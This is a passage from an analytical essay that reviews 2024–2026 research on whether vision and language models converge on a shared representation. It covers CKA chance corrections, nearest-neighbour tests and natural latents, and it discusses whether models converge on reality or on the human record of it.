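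Researchers have not ruled out a mundane explanation for even the first claim. Ramidi and Scharp compare embedding to putting different files into a ZIP archive, which gives them all the same format whatever they contain. Many training methods pull matching items together and spread everything else evenly over a sphere, which could make separately trained models easier to map onto each other than their contents warrant.

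Researchers also still disagree about how much structure the models share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that overlap between neighbourhoods is too weak a criterion to support a claim about whole representations, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relational structure aligns at both local and global scales, even after correction for chance.

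## Experiments that narrow the claim of convergence

In the original experiments, Huh and colleagues found a similarity of at most 0.16 between vision and language models, with higher scores for more capable language models. In 2026, five research teams examined what such scores are evidence for. They disagree on several points, but each arrives at a weaker claim than step 1 of the critique.

### Chance similarity grows with model size

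Gröger and colleagues point out that bigger models can score higher on a measure like CKA for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose two models assign pure noise to each of $n$ inputs, with $d$ random numbers per embedding. CKA in effect pairs every neuron of one model with every neuron of the other and adds up the squared covariances. The covariance of two unrelated neurons is zero on average, but its square averages about $1/(n-1)$, and squares can't cancel. With $d^2$ pairs of neurons, the total is about $d^2/n$. The denominator of CKA, which compares each model with itself, comes to roughly $d + d^2/n$. So the score expected by chance is about

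$$\frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, the chance level is 0.5. At 8,192 neurons, the width of the study's widest model, it is 0.89. Real embeddings have a lower chance level because they vary mostly along a few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle*, a re-analysis by Dai Shi and colleagues, gives the exact average over random shuffles as the geometric mean of the two models' effective dimensions (roughly, how many directions the embeddings spread over), divided by $n-1$. Two models that each have an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs by chance.

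Depth also inflates the similarity score, because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. That growth is slow, but deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

### The permutation correction

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how high a pair of models would score if their inputs had nothing to do with each other:

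1. Score every pair of layers on the true pairing of images and captions, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, score all the pairs of layers again, and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 200.
4. Sort the 201 scores, including the true one, and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
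5. Rescale the true score so that anything up to the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The search for the best pair of layers has to be repeated for each shuffle. In tests on pure noise, correcting each pair separately and then picking the best one still gave deeper models higher scores.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the images and captions from 2024. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. It stayed near 0.85 for the mutual nearest-neighbour score, because that score's chance level is about 1% whatever the model's size. Video models gave a similar result, although the neighbour score rose with language ability only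 for the two larger video models.

The correction weakens the 2024 paper less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues had already found only a weak trend with CKA. It does weaken the broader claim of global convergence.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between close neighbours, and found no alignment after correction. Different models therefore place the same inputs near each other, but apparently not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's discussion of relatives in the *Categories*. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because two models with the same distances between all inputs must also have the same nearest neighbours,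 but the reverse doesn't hold.

The correction can itself distort a trend. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.5 with some vision model and a threshold of 0.3, and a large one has a CKA of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5. Their corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger model now looks less similar. Shi and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They computed the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models, in four families:

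| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that match best. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right, though the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA trends are based on only three model sizes each.

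Another result from Shi and colleagues casts more doubt on the Aristotelian hypothesis. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend with model size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it means that growth in neighbour overlap with size can depend on a minor preprocessing choice.

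### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

In a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images, a photograph of a car has few other cars near it. A vision model and a language model may both pick those few as its nearest neighbours because everything else is further away. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when there are better candidates, by keeping the original images and captions as queries and searching for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million image-caption pairs.

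As the collections grew, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the vision model DINOv2 and a small OpenLLaMA model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both models found much closer neighbours in the larger collections, but different ones. For example, the vision model might retrieve an image of a car in the same pose, while the language model might retrieve a caption about the same make of car.

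Whether this counts against convergence depends on how finely agreement is measured. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million, so the second test measures agreement on far finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues always used the closest 1% instead, the score stayed level as the collection grew. Even with ten neighbours, agreement rose relative to chance, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. (The paper gives the last figure as about 800, which would fit a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of 1% can't be convergence, however unlikely it is by chance.

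The larger collection is a harder test but a fair one, because some pairs of models pass it. After the same expansion, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62. One of those pairs is two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which are hardly independent, but another is DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which learned in quite different ways.

Shi and colleagues measured the same effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the set multiplied the typical vision–language score by about 0.67 and the score between two vision models by about 0.86. Chance agreement would halve with each doubling. Scores between language models that differed only in their random starting point fell by almost nothing. So part of the drop comes from the finer scale, and its steepness depends on which models are compared. This refutes the claim that vision and language models have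 the same representation, but it doesn't bear on the claim that they group things in broadly the same way.

Poor captions don't explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write detailed new captions of around 500 words for the million-image collection, and the scores were higher but still fell. They also compared models on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model, then correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.82 for two vision models from different families. Pairs of a vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the level typical of vision pairs, and lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words didn't raise the correlation further.

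Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on the broad categories but arrange the detail differently. They compare the models to species that each live in their own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as an animal perceives it. But within a single category, vision–language agreement reached 77–85% of the vision level, a higher share than for the ranking as a whole. The models must therefore disagree partly about how distances within categories compare with distances between them.

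### Several captions per image, and newer models

The derivation behind the Platonic hypothesis assumes that each event produces exactly one image and one text. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding up to eleven captions per image, or up to twelve images per caption. Neighbour scores fell by a factor of ten or more, from 0.119 to 0.012 when they added images.

This drop is weak evidence about the models. If a caption now has twelve images, the nearest neighbours of each image will mostly be the other eleven, while the caption's neighbours are still captions of other scenes. CKA on the same data hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues accept that the drop comes from a limitation of the measure. Differences between what images and texts contain may still limit convergence, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

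They also checked whether newer language models continue the 2024 trend. They fitted a straight line that predicts a model's similarity to DINOv2 from its benchmark score, using 19 models from the original study, and then applied it to 36 newer models. In the table, 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is as good as always guessing the newer models' average, and a negative number is worse.

| Benchmark | Fit on the original models | Prediction of newer models |
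| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| Logic (LogiQA2) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The last three rows are weak evidence because the line fitted the original models poorly. The science questions are a better test because the original models followed a clear trend, which then stopped. Newer models that beat the best original model were no closer to DINOv2. Newer models without extra training to follow instructions also levelled off, so that training isn't the reason. The choice of measure isn't the reason either, since the prediction failed on all six benchmarks with CKA.

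In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Koepke and colleagues called the evidence for convergence "fragile" and wrote that the trend "does not hold for newer models". The revised version is more careful and says that the trend saturates on reasoning benchmarks. That is compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which similarity rises only to a ceiling. Koepke and colleagues also kept the vision models fixed, so better ones might raise the ceiling. The comparison requires access to a model's internals, which excludes the strongest closed models. Still, anyone who expects models to keep growing more alike as they improve now needs new evidence.

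### Global structure without exact distances

The neighbour score depends on which inputs are close together, whereas CKA also depends on how far apart they are. When Gröger and colleagues contrasted the two, they therefore changed both the scale of the comparison and the kind of agreement required. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, by Junwon You and colleagues, separates these two changes.

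The team needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so it used the minimum spanning tree. This tree links the two closest inputs, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the inputs are connected. With 1,024 inputs, this takes 1,023 links. The similarity of two models is the share of links their trees have in common.

With the same permutation correction, each of the same 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. The team concludes that structure also converges globally and that the purely local reading is therefore too narrow.

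They then made shared links count for less when their lengths differed. With $D_A$ and $D_B$ as the length of a link in the two models, each rescaled by a typical large distance in that model, the link's weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the threshold in the permutation correction. A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. The tree score kept 83% of its original value at $\tau = 1$, 35% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 5.5% at $\tau = 0.01$. The neighbour score, weighted the same way, kept 86%, 39% and 5.8%.

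The strictest figures are less bad than they look, because at $\tau = 0.01$ even a 1% difference in length removes most of a link's weight, and two separately trained networks are unlikely to match that closely. The more important result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the tolerance tightened. Larger models agree more on what belongs together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more on distances.

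The evidence for *global* structure is also weaker than it first appears. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link that can connect the input to the others. Shi and colleagues found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were nearest-neighbour links. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score with $k = 1$, which helps explain why the two measures ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.968). The models do share some global structure, because the remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, so there is no clear evidence that models are converging on that structure.

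Two models might also rank the distances between pairs of items in the same order but stretch some ranges of distance more than others. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen to two idealized contrastive learners with different training objectives. They found almost no sign of it in real vision and language models. Allowing any order-preserving curve between the two sets of distances explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did, so the models do disagree about which pairs are closer.

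Shi and colleagues also offer some evidence on why training runs do or don't agree. They trained very simple networks to compress and reconstruct their input using only linear steps. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met the team's preset standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data. With the penalty, which pushes networks towards simple solutions, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. Image classifiers behaved differently, since all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours at 250,000 images even without the penalty. The results from the linear networks give some support to the simplicity bias proposed by Huh and colleagues, but those networks are far simpler than a modern language model.

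### Untrained models and different reasoning

A shuffled baseline shows how similar two models would be if their inputs were unrelated, but not whether their similarity comes from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, instead used untrained language models with random weights as a baseline. They compared 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The untrained models also scored higher on nearest-neighbour similarity, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

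Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture, and that training makes models less alike. An untrained network probably does little more than blend the words of a problem, and since every model receives the same words, the results are similar. The permutation correction wouldn't remove this similarity, because shuffling the problems eliminates it from the chance baseline. Above-chance similarity in the other studies therefore isn't necessarily learned, at least where models read the same text. This is less of a concern when comparing a vision model with a language model, since a photograph and its caption share no words.

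Usama and Chang use raw CKA, without the correction for width, which makes the CKA values hard to interpret, though it can't account for the neighbour result, whose chance level is under 1%. The figure of 0.612 also seems at odds with others in the paper, such as a CKA of 0.944 between the middle layers of trained models, which is higher than the untrained average. Whether trained or untrained models look more alike may depend on which layers are averaged. The result is a good reason to include untrained models in every such study, but it is weaker evidence that training makes models less alike.

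Usama and Chang also tested whether similar representations go with similar reasoning. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs of models. This suggests that models represent a problem in similar ways at first and then work towards an answer differently.

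The models were also more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Two models with more than 70 billion parameters showed about the same difference. If models grew alike by representing reality correctly, we would expect the opposite. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems a model's attention spreads thinly over the whole text, which reduces the differences between models. But the pattern reversed in mathematics (0.76 on hard problems, 0.89 on easy ones) and almost vanished on common-sense problems, so it isn't general. Mathematics may differ because there are few correct ways to do a sum.

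Usama and Chang's last experiment is less convincing. A classifier trained on one model's representations was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Deleting the directions the classifier relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. They infer that models share information about correctness without using it, but the classifier was so weak that it may have found the wrong directions.

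The split between early and late layers could support the critique or weaken it. If the early layers of every model discard some fact about how a person depends on others, no later layer can recover it, however differently the models reason. But if the early layers keep the fact, models that reason differently may also differ in whether they use it, in which case a shared encoding would not produce a shared blind spot.

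### Which convergence survives

Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to any of these five studies. In January 2026, before the studies appeared, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the question was far from settled. Isola finds cases where models converge more compelling than those where they may not, because "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, thinks the differences reveal more. Isola's preference makes sense for explaining what models share. Anyone assessing the critique must also consider the differences, because the assumption at issue could be in the part that models don't share.

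Models trained on images and models trained on text still agree on broad groupings far more often than expected by chance. They disagree on finer distinctions and on the distances between items, and it is no longer clear that better models will agree more. Koepke and colleagues would not call the remaining agreement local, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set.

Language models agree with each other in much finer detail. In the ImageNet experiment, six of them ordered captions within a single category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across model families. Some of this agreement may come from processing the same words through similar architectures, as the untrained models suggest, and much of the rest may come from similar training text. Either source is compatible with the critique, which requires only that the models be alike.

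The claim in Step 1, that independently trained models converge on a shared representation of the world, is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a narrower claim that language models represent text in very similar ways and sort the world into the same broad groups as vision models do. All these models could therefore share an assumption about things in general, because such an assumption would probably appear in those groups if it appeared anywhere. But the similarity doesn't establish that they do share one, since two models can sort the world into the same groups and still differ on whether the members of a group depend on one another.

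## Whether models converge on reality or on the human record of it

If the broad groupings on which models agree do carry an assumption of separability, whether that helps the critique depends on why the models agree. If training brings them all closer to how the world is, their agreement is evidence that the world consists of separate things, and step 3, that separability is false in important cases, becomes less plausible. But if they agree because they learned from the same text and photographs through similar networks, their agreement is weaker evidence, like that of witnesses who all read the same newspaper, and the assumption may be an artefact. The critique needs this second explanation or something close to it, but that limits the critique, because an artefact of the data should disappear when the data change.

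A mixed explanation is also possible, because a false assumption can improve predictions. Suppose a scene has 100 objects. A learner that assumes they don't interact only has to learn how each one behaves. A learner that allows any two to interact has another 4,950 possible interactions to consider, and if only twenty of them matter, it will need a lot of data before it stops finding interactions that aren't there. With less data, the false assumption that the objects don't interact gives better predictions, so every model may adopt it. A critic can then keep step 3 and still grant that the world shapes what models learn. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) defends a pragmatist view that is compatible with this. In its example, a hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is but has no use for a simulation of the prey's particles.

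### The realist explanation

Huh and colleagues use $Z$ for the reality behind the data, a series of events that cameras, microphones and writers each record in their own way. A model that captures the statistics of its recordings well enough also captures those of $Z$. In their derivation, the statistics of $Z$ are the table of pointwise mutual information. They also say the laws of nature are probably simple, so a network's preference for simple solutions should lead it in the right direction. But their proof assumes very little about $Z$. They allow that an event may be only a label that ties an image to a sentence, which would not change the mathematics.

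Gyges, in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, makes the bolder claim that there is only one world, so there is only one true map of it, and every model holds a part. Gyges thinks it unlikely that models merely absorb human categories, because image models that have never seen a label still match text models. This argument underestimates how much photographers' choices shape a photograph. People who have a word for oranges also photograph them, centering them in the frame and leaving the background out of focus. A network could learn from pictures alone to divide a scene into things as people do.

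*Representing Beauty* (2025) appeals instead to the similarity between how human brains and models represent things, which supposedly rules out shared datasets and architectures as the explanation. But human beings decided what to photograph and write down, so we'd expect brains and models to match if models learn the human viewpoint. Other animals provide better evidence. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Cichy and colleagues found similar patterns in human and macaque brains in response to the same 92 images. This supports realism because macaques don't take photographs, but only modestly, because they share our kind of eyes and hands and much of our evolutionary history.

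A broader comparison, across animal species, poses a problem for the critique. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers carry very different information, yet each can reveal a solid object that blocks the way. Bosch and colleagues, who otherwise reject universal convergence, therefore think it plausible that all animals represent some basic features of this kind. A view of the world as solid, separate bodies may be among the best candidates for a universal representation, because the world does contain obstacles. The critic has to argue that models also assume separateness where it fails, as with people who depend on one another.

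### Natural latents

The most precise form of realism about concepts is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, such as temperature, and that very different minds will settle on roughly the same ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

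They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains how the parts are related by means of a latent, a variable that neither of them observes directly, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, one part gives no further information about the other:

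$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

For example, let the parts be two well-separated lumps of gas in a closed container at equilibrium. A measurement of either lump gives the temperature of both, so temperature meets the redundancy condition. To someone who already knows the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one lump reveal nothing about those in the other, so it also meets the mediation condition. (In real gases, both hold only approximately.)

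If Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural, she can compute it from any latent of Bob's that also mediates between the parts. Both parts contain $\Lambda$, and in Bob's model everything the parts have in common passes through his latent, so his latent must contain $\Lambda$ too. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between them, so Alice's latent must be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

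The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. Usually the same side comes up more often in both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

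This is a good argument that different minds can share concepts, but it doesn't show that they must. Many systems have no natural latent, and real models don't make identical predictions. More importantly for the critique, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the natural latent can depend on that division. Suppose someone measures the temperatures of a kitchen and a cellar on Monday and again on Tuesday. Neither temperature changes overnight, and the two are unrelated. If the parts are the two days, each part reveals both temperatures, and the natural latent is the pair of them. If the parts are the two rooms, neither part gives any information about the other, and the natural latent is empty.

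The theorem assumes a division into parts, so it can't show that the division is right, and someone who rejects separability could accept the whole proof. The theorem also doesn't commit anyone to things that exist on their own, because a natural latent captures what the parts have in common. Temperature, for example, is a property of the gas rather than of any one molecule.

### Data with a human viewpoint

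The LessWrong essay that spelled out the hopeful case for convergence argues against that case. Its main objection is that models learn from recordings made by people, who design the recording devices around their own senses and theories and choose what to record and keep. Since the same people take the photographs and write the text, mostly about the same subjects, image and text models should become similar even if they learn nothing beyond the human viewpoint.

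Ramidi and Scharp give examples of how far human perception and judgment shape recorded data. An ordinary photograph records only light with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, because human eyes detect nothing else. JPEG compression discards details that people tend not to notice. Audio has two channels because we have two ears, and is typically sampled 44,100 times per second because of the range of human hearing. Even brain scans record only the signals that researchers consider relevant.

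They explain the similarity between models as the result of a causal chain. Things that occur together in the world also occur together in people's experience, so people put them together in texts and pictures, and embeddings pick up the pattern. For instance, someone describing a hike will probably use "mountain" and "trail" in the same story. Because the chain starts with the world, the contrast between reality and the human record is less sharp than it first appears. How much human experience filters out or adds along the way is still in dispute.

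Models share architectures and training methods as well as data. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity that remains after training to similar architectures and text statistics, and deny that it is evidence of a common model of reality. But if Ramidi and Scharp are right, reality partly shapes those text statistics. *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement emerge reliably across separate training runs. If so, some shared structure could come from how models are trained rather than from the world or from people.

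The LessWrong essay also challenges temperature, the showpiece of the natural abstraction hypothesis. To get from molecules to thermodynamics, physicists divide the space of possible microscopic arrangements into cells and count them. Nothing in the motion of the molecules dictates how to do this, so other observers might arrive at other summaries. Part of this objection is harmless. If a macroscopic state fills a volume $V$ of the space and each cell has volume $c$, its entropy is $k_B \log(V/c)$, and the difference between two states is

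$$k_B \log\frac{V_1}{c} - k_B \log\frac{V_2}{c} = k_B \log\frac{V_1}{V_2}.$$

Although the size of the cells cancels out, temperature still depends on which arrangements an observer groups into one macroscopic state. A being that could track every molecule might have no use for temperature, but any observer who can only measure gas in bulk would find it useful. The essay therefore shows that temperature depends on what an observer can do, not that it is a human invention.

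Physicists also need different theories at different scales. Ray optics works well when the wavelength of light is tiny compared with everything around it, but it predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, so physicists need wave optics there. If physics is a patchwork of theories like these, data from every scale may not add up to a single representation. Realism can survive this, since physicists manage to use several theories at once and a large network could presumably do the same. But separability might then be an excellent approximation for cups on a table and a bad one for entangled particles. Models could represent reality accurately where most of their data come from and still be wrong elsewhere.

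### Similarity, use and content

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers an alternative to realism that draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games need not share any one feature, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. On this view, categories are useful compressions, and vision and language models agree because seeing and speaking belong to the same human practice. Physical constraints limit that practice but don't fully determine it. The shared geometry then reflects the practice at a particular time, and the practice keeps changing. If separability is part of that geometry, it could be a habit of a particular period, which is close to Andreotti's claim that AI systems carry the ontology of modernity. In that case, models trained on text from different periods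 should differ in this respect.

*The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, raises an older problem from the philosophy of mind that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. We'd like to say that the state represents a dog and that the system mistook the horse for one. But if we go only by what activates it, the state could equally well represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and then the system made no mistake. Similarity scores can't solve this problem, because two models that confuse the same horses with dogs will match perfectly.

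A common answer is that content depends on function, meaning what the rest of the system uses the state for. Some philosophers tie function to evolutionary history, which language models don't have, but Landau and Keren point to Nicholas Shea's view that learning can also give a state its function. They recommend studying how the parts of a network use one another's output to carry out particular tasks. This advice applies to both sides, because similarity between models doesn't show that they represent reality or that they represent the world as separable. To establish the second claim, a critic would have to show, for example, that a model's later layers use its representation of a nurse as if nurses had nothing to do with patients.

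Ramidi and Scharp object to the Platonic conclusion, which they interpret as the claim that the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental. In both English and Portuguese, the embedding of the word for dragon is close to those for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents, even though there are no dragons to explain the match. Words like "hot" and "cold" describe our reactions more than the world. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both into room-temperature water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. "Twice as hot" isn't objective either, since a rise from 5°C to 10°C doubles the temperature in Celsius but is a rise from 41° to 50° in Fahrenheit.

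Huh and colleagues could answer that they never claimed that every word refers to something fundamental. People's writing about dragons is part of the world, and a good statistical model should include it. But the example does show that models can agree in detail about something that doesn't exist, which is a premise the critic needs.

The last objection is that a preference for simple solutions needn't lead networks to the categories that are fundamental in nature, because simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates this. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems the simpler idea, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

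The same may be true of separability. One description of the world might start with things and add the relations between them, while another starts with relations and treats things as the points where they meet. If both fit every possible observation, convergence on one of them would be evidence about networks or human language rather than about the world. But then neither description would miss any facts, so there would be no blind spot. The critique therefore requires cases where the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

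### Whether wider data would remove the artefacts

Realists can reply that all these distortions will fade as training data become more varied. Huh and colleagues imagine a model trained on the entire internet and every scientific measurement ever made. They expect that very few representations would fit so much data. A quirk of one camera or website would hardly matter to such a model.

Variety only removes errors that differ between sources, however. Suppose that each of $n$ datasets gives a value for some quantity $\theta$, with an error $e_i$ of its own and a bias $b$ that they all share. Their average is

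$$\bar{x} = \theta + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the last term shrinks as $n$ grows, but $b$ stays the same. The LessWrong essay makes this point about human measurement, arguing that even a dataset of everything would record it only as people measure it. Huh and colleagues concede something similar about bias in general, since they expect larger models to reproduce the biases of their data more accurately, not to remove them.

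Bosch and colleagues doubt that greater capacity would help either. A bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not see the world as a human does, because it would have a bee's eyes, body and needs. They accept that one enormous model might contain every animal's representation, but think it would need a way to select the information that matters in a given situation. That selection could bring back a limited point of view.

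These are good reasons to think that a human bias *could* survive any amount of data, but they don't show that this one would. The human record includes many corrections to its own errors. People discovered quantum entanglement with instruments they had built, and the papers about it are presumably in the training data, along with much ecology, sociology and contemplative writing. A critic who blames the data has to explain why models would learn the assumption and not the evidence against it. One answer is that the evidence is rare compared with ordinary talk of separate things, but then the blind spot depends on the proportions of the training data, which developers can change.

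### Evidence from outside the human viewpoint

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to use data other than photographs and prose. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins on five datasets. Models with different kinds of input, training tasks and architectures had significantly similar representations, and the similarity grew as the models performed better. Photographers' habits can't explain this similarity, so it is some of the best evidence for realism.

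Convergence among models trained on molecules and materials can't vindicate separability, because their data describe matter as collections of atoms. The division into parts is there before training starts. Much of the data also come from quantum-mechanical calculations rather than measurements, so the models could be converging on a theory that people programmed into the computers. This is less of a problem for realism than shared photographs would be, because the theory is extremely good.

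Astronomy allows researchers to test a representation against physical law instead of human judgement. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) points out that physics determines every feature of the data and that several instruments can observe the same object. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) had already used astronomy as an external reference for the Platonic hypothesis. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) extended this work using 36 already trained networks. They compared each network's representations of Subaru telescope images with representations of the same objects in infrared images, images from another survey, or spectra. In all 139 comparisons, neighbourhoods overlapped more than chance would explain.

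They then tested whether the representations encode physics in the same way. Using the Subaru images and those of COSMOS-Web, an infrared survey, they fitted a linear formula that predicts an object's redshift (how much its light has stretched on the way to us) from a network's representation of one survey's images. The formula explained about half of the variation in redshift on new images from the same survey. On images from the other survey, it did worse than guessing the average in all 31 cases, with a median $R^2$ of −1.43.

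Such a failure can occur even when the two representations have identical structure. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 1, 2 and 3, and a network places them at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) for one survey and at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) for another. The two kernels are the same. The formula "take the first number" is perfect for the first survey but returns zero for every galaxy in the second, which gives an $R^2$ of 1 − 14/2 = −6. Refitting would fix this, since the formula "take the second number" is perfect for the second survey. Duraphe and colleagues did not allow refitting because they wanted to know whether one formula works for both surveys.

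Another of their results is harder for realists to explain. When the team statistically removed brightness, colour and redshift from the representations, most of the overlap between neighbourhoods remained. The overlap therefore comes mostly from something else, possibly other physical properties such as a galaxy's shape. Larger networks didn't show stronger alignment either. However, the image comparisons used the same network for both surveys, so they provide little evidence on whether different networks converge.

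The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which models converge partly on reality and partly on the human record of it. Convergence among models of matter is hard to attribute to human habits alone, and the astronomy results show that representations can have similar neighbourhoods yet differ in how the physics is read off them. Bangachev and colleagues consider the evidence for convergence overwhelming but note that there is still no consensus on what models are converging to.

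Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing models trained on data from very different languages and cultures, or comparing models with the brains of other species. If separability comes from a particular culture, it should be weaker in models trained on text from a culture that describes people mainly through their relations. This would be hard to test at scale because there may be too little such text to train a capable model, and a less capable model could differ just because it is less capable.

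They also propose simulated worlds, in which researchers know the true structure because they built it. To test separability, researchers could build one world in which every object has its own state, and another in which an object's behavior depends on its relations in a way that no list of separate states can capture. They would train the same kinds of network on images and descriptions of each. If realism is right, the networks should learn different structures in the two worlds. If networks divide both worlds into objects with their own states however much data they get, the assumption must come from their architecture or training method, since no human chose the data. If the mixed explanation is right, networks in the relational world should divide it this way at first and stop doing so once they have enough data, provided that the data include enough cases where the division leads to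 wrong predictions.

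## What separability means and when assuming it is a mistake

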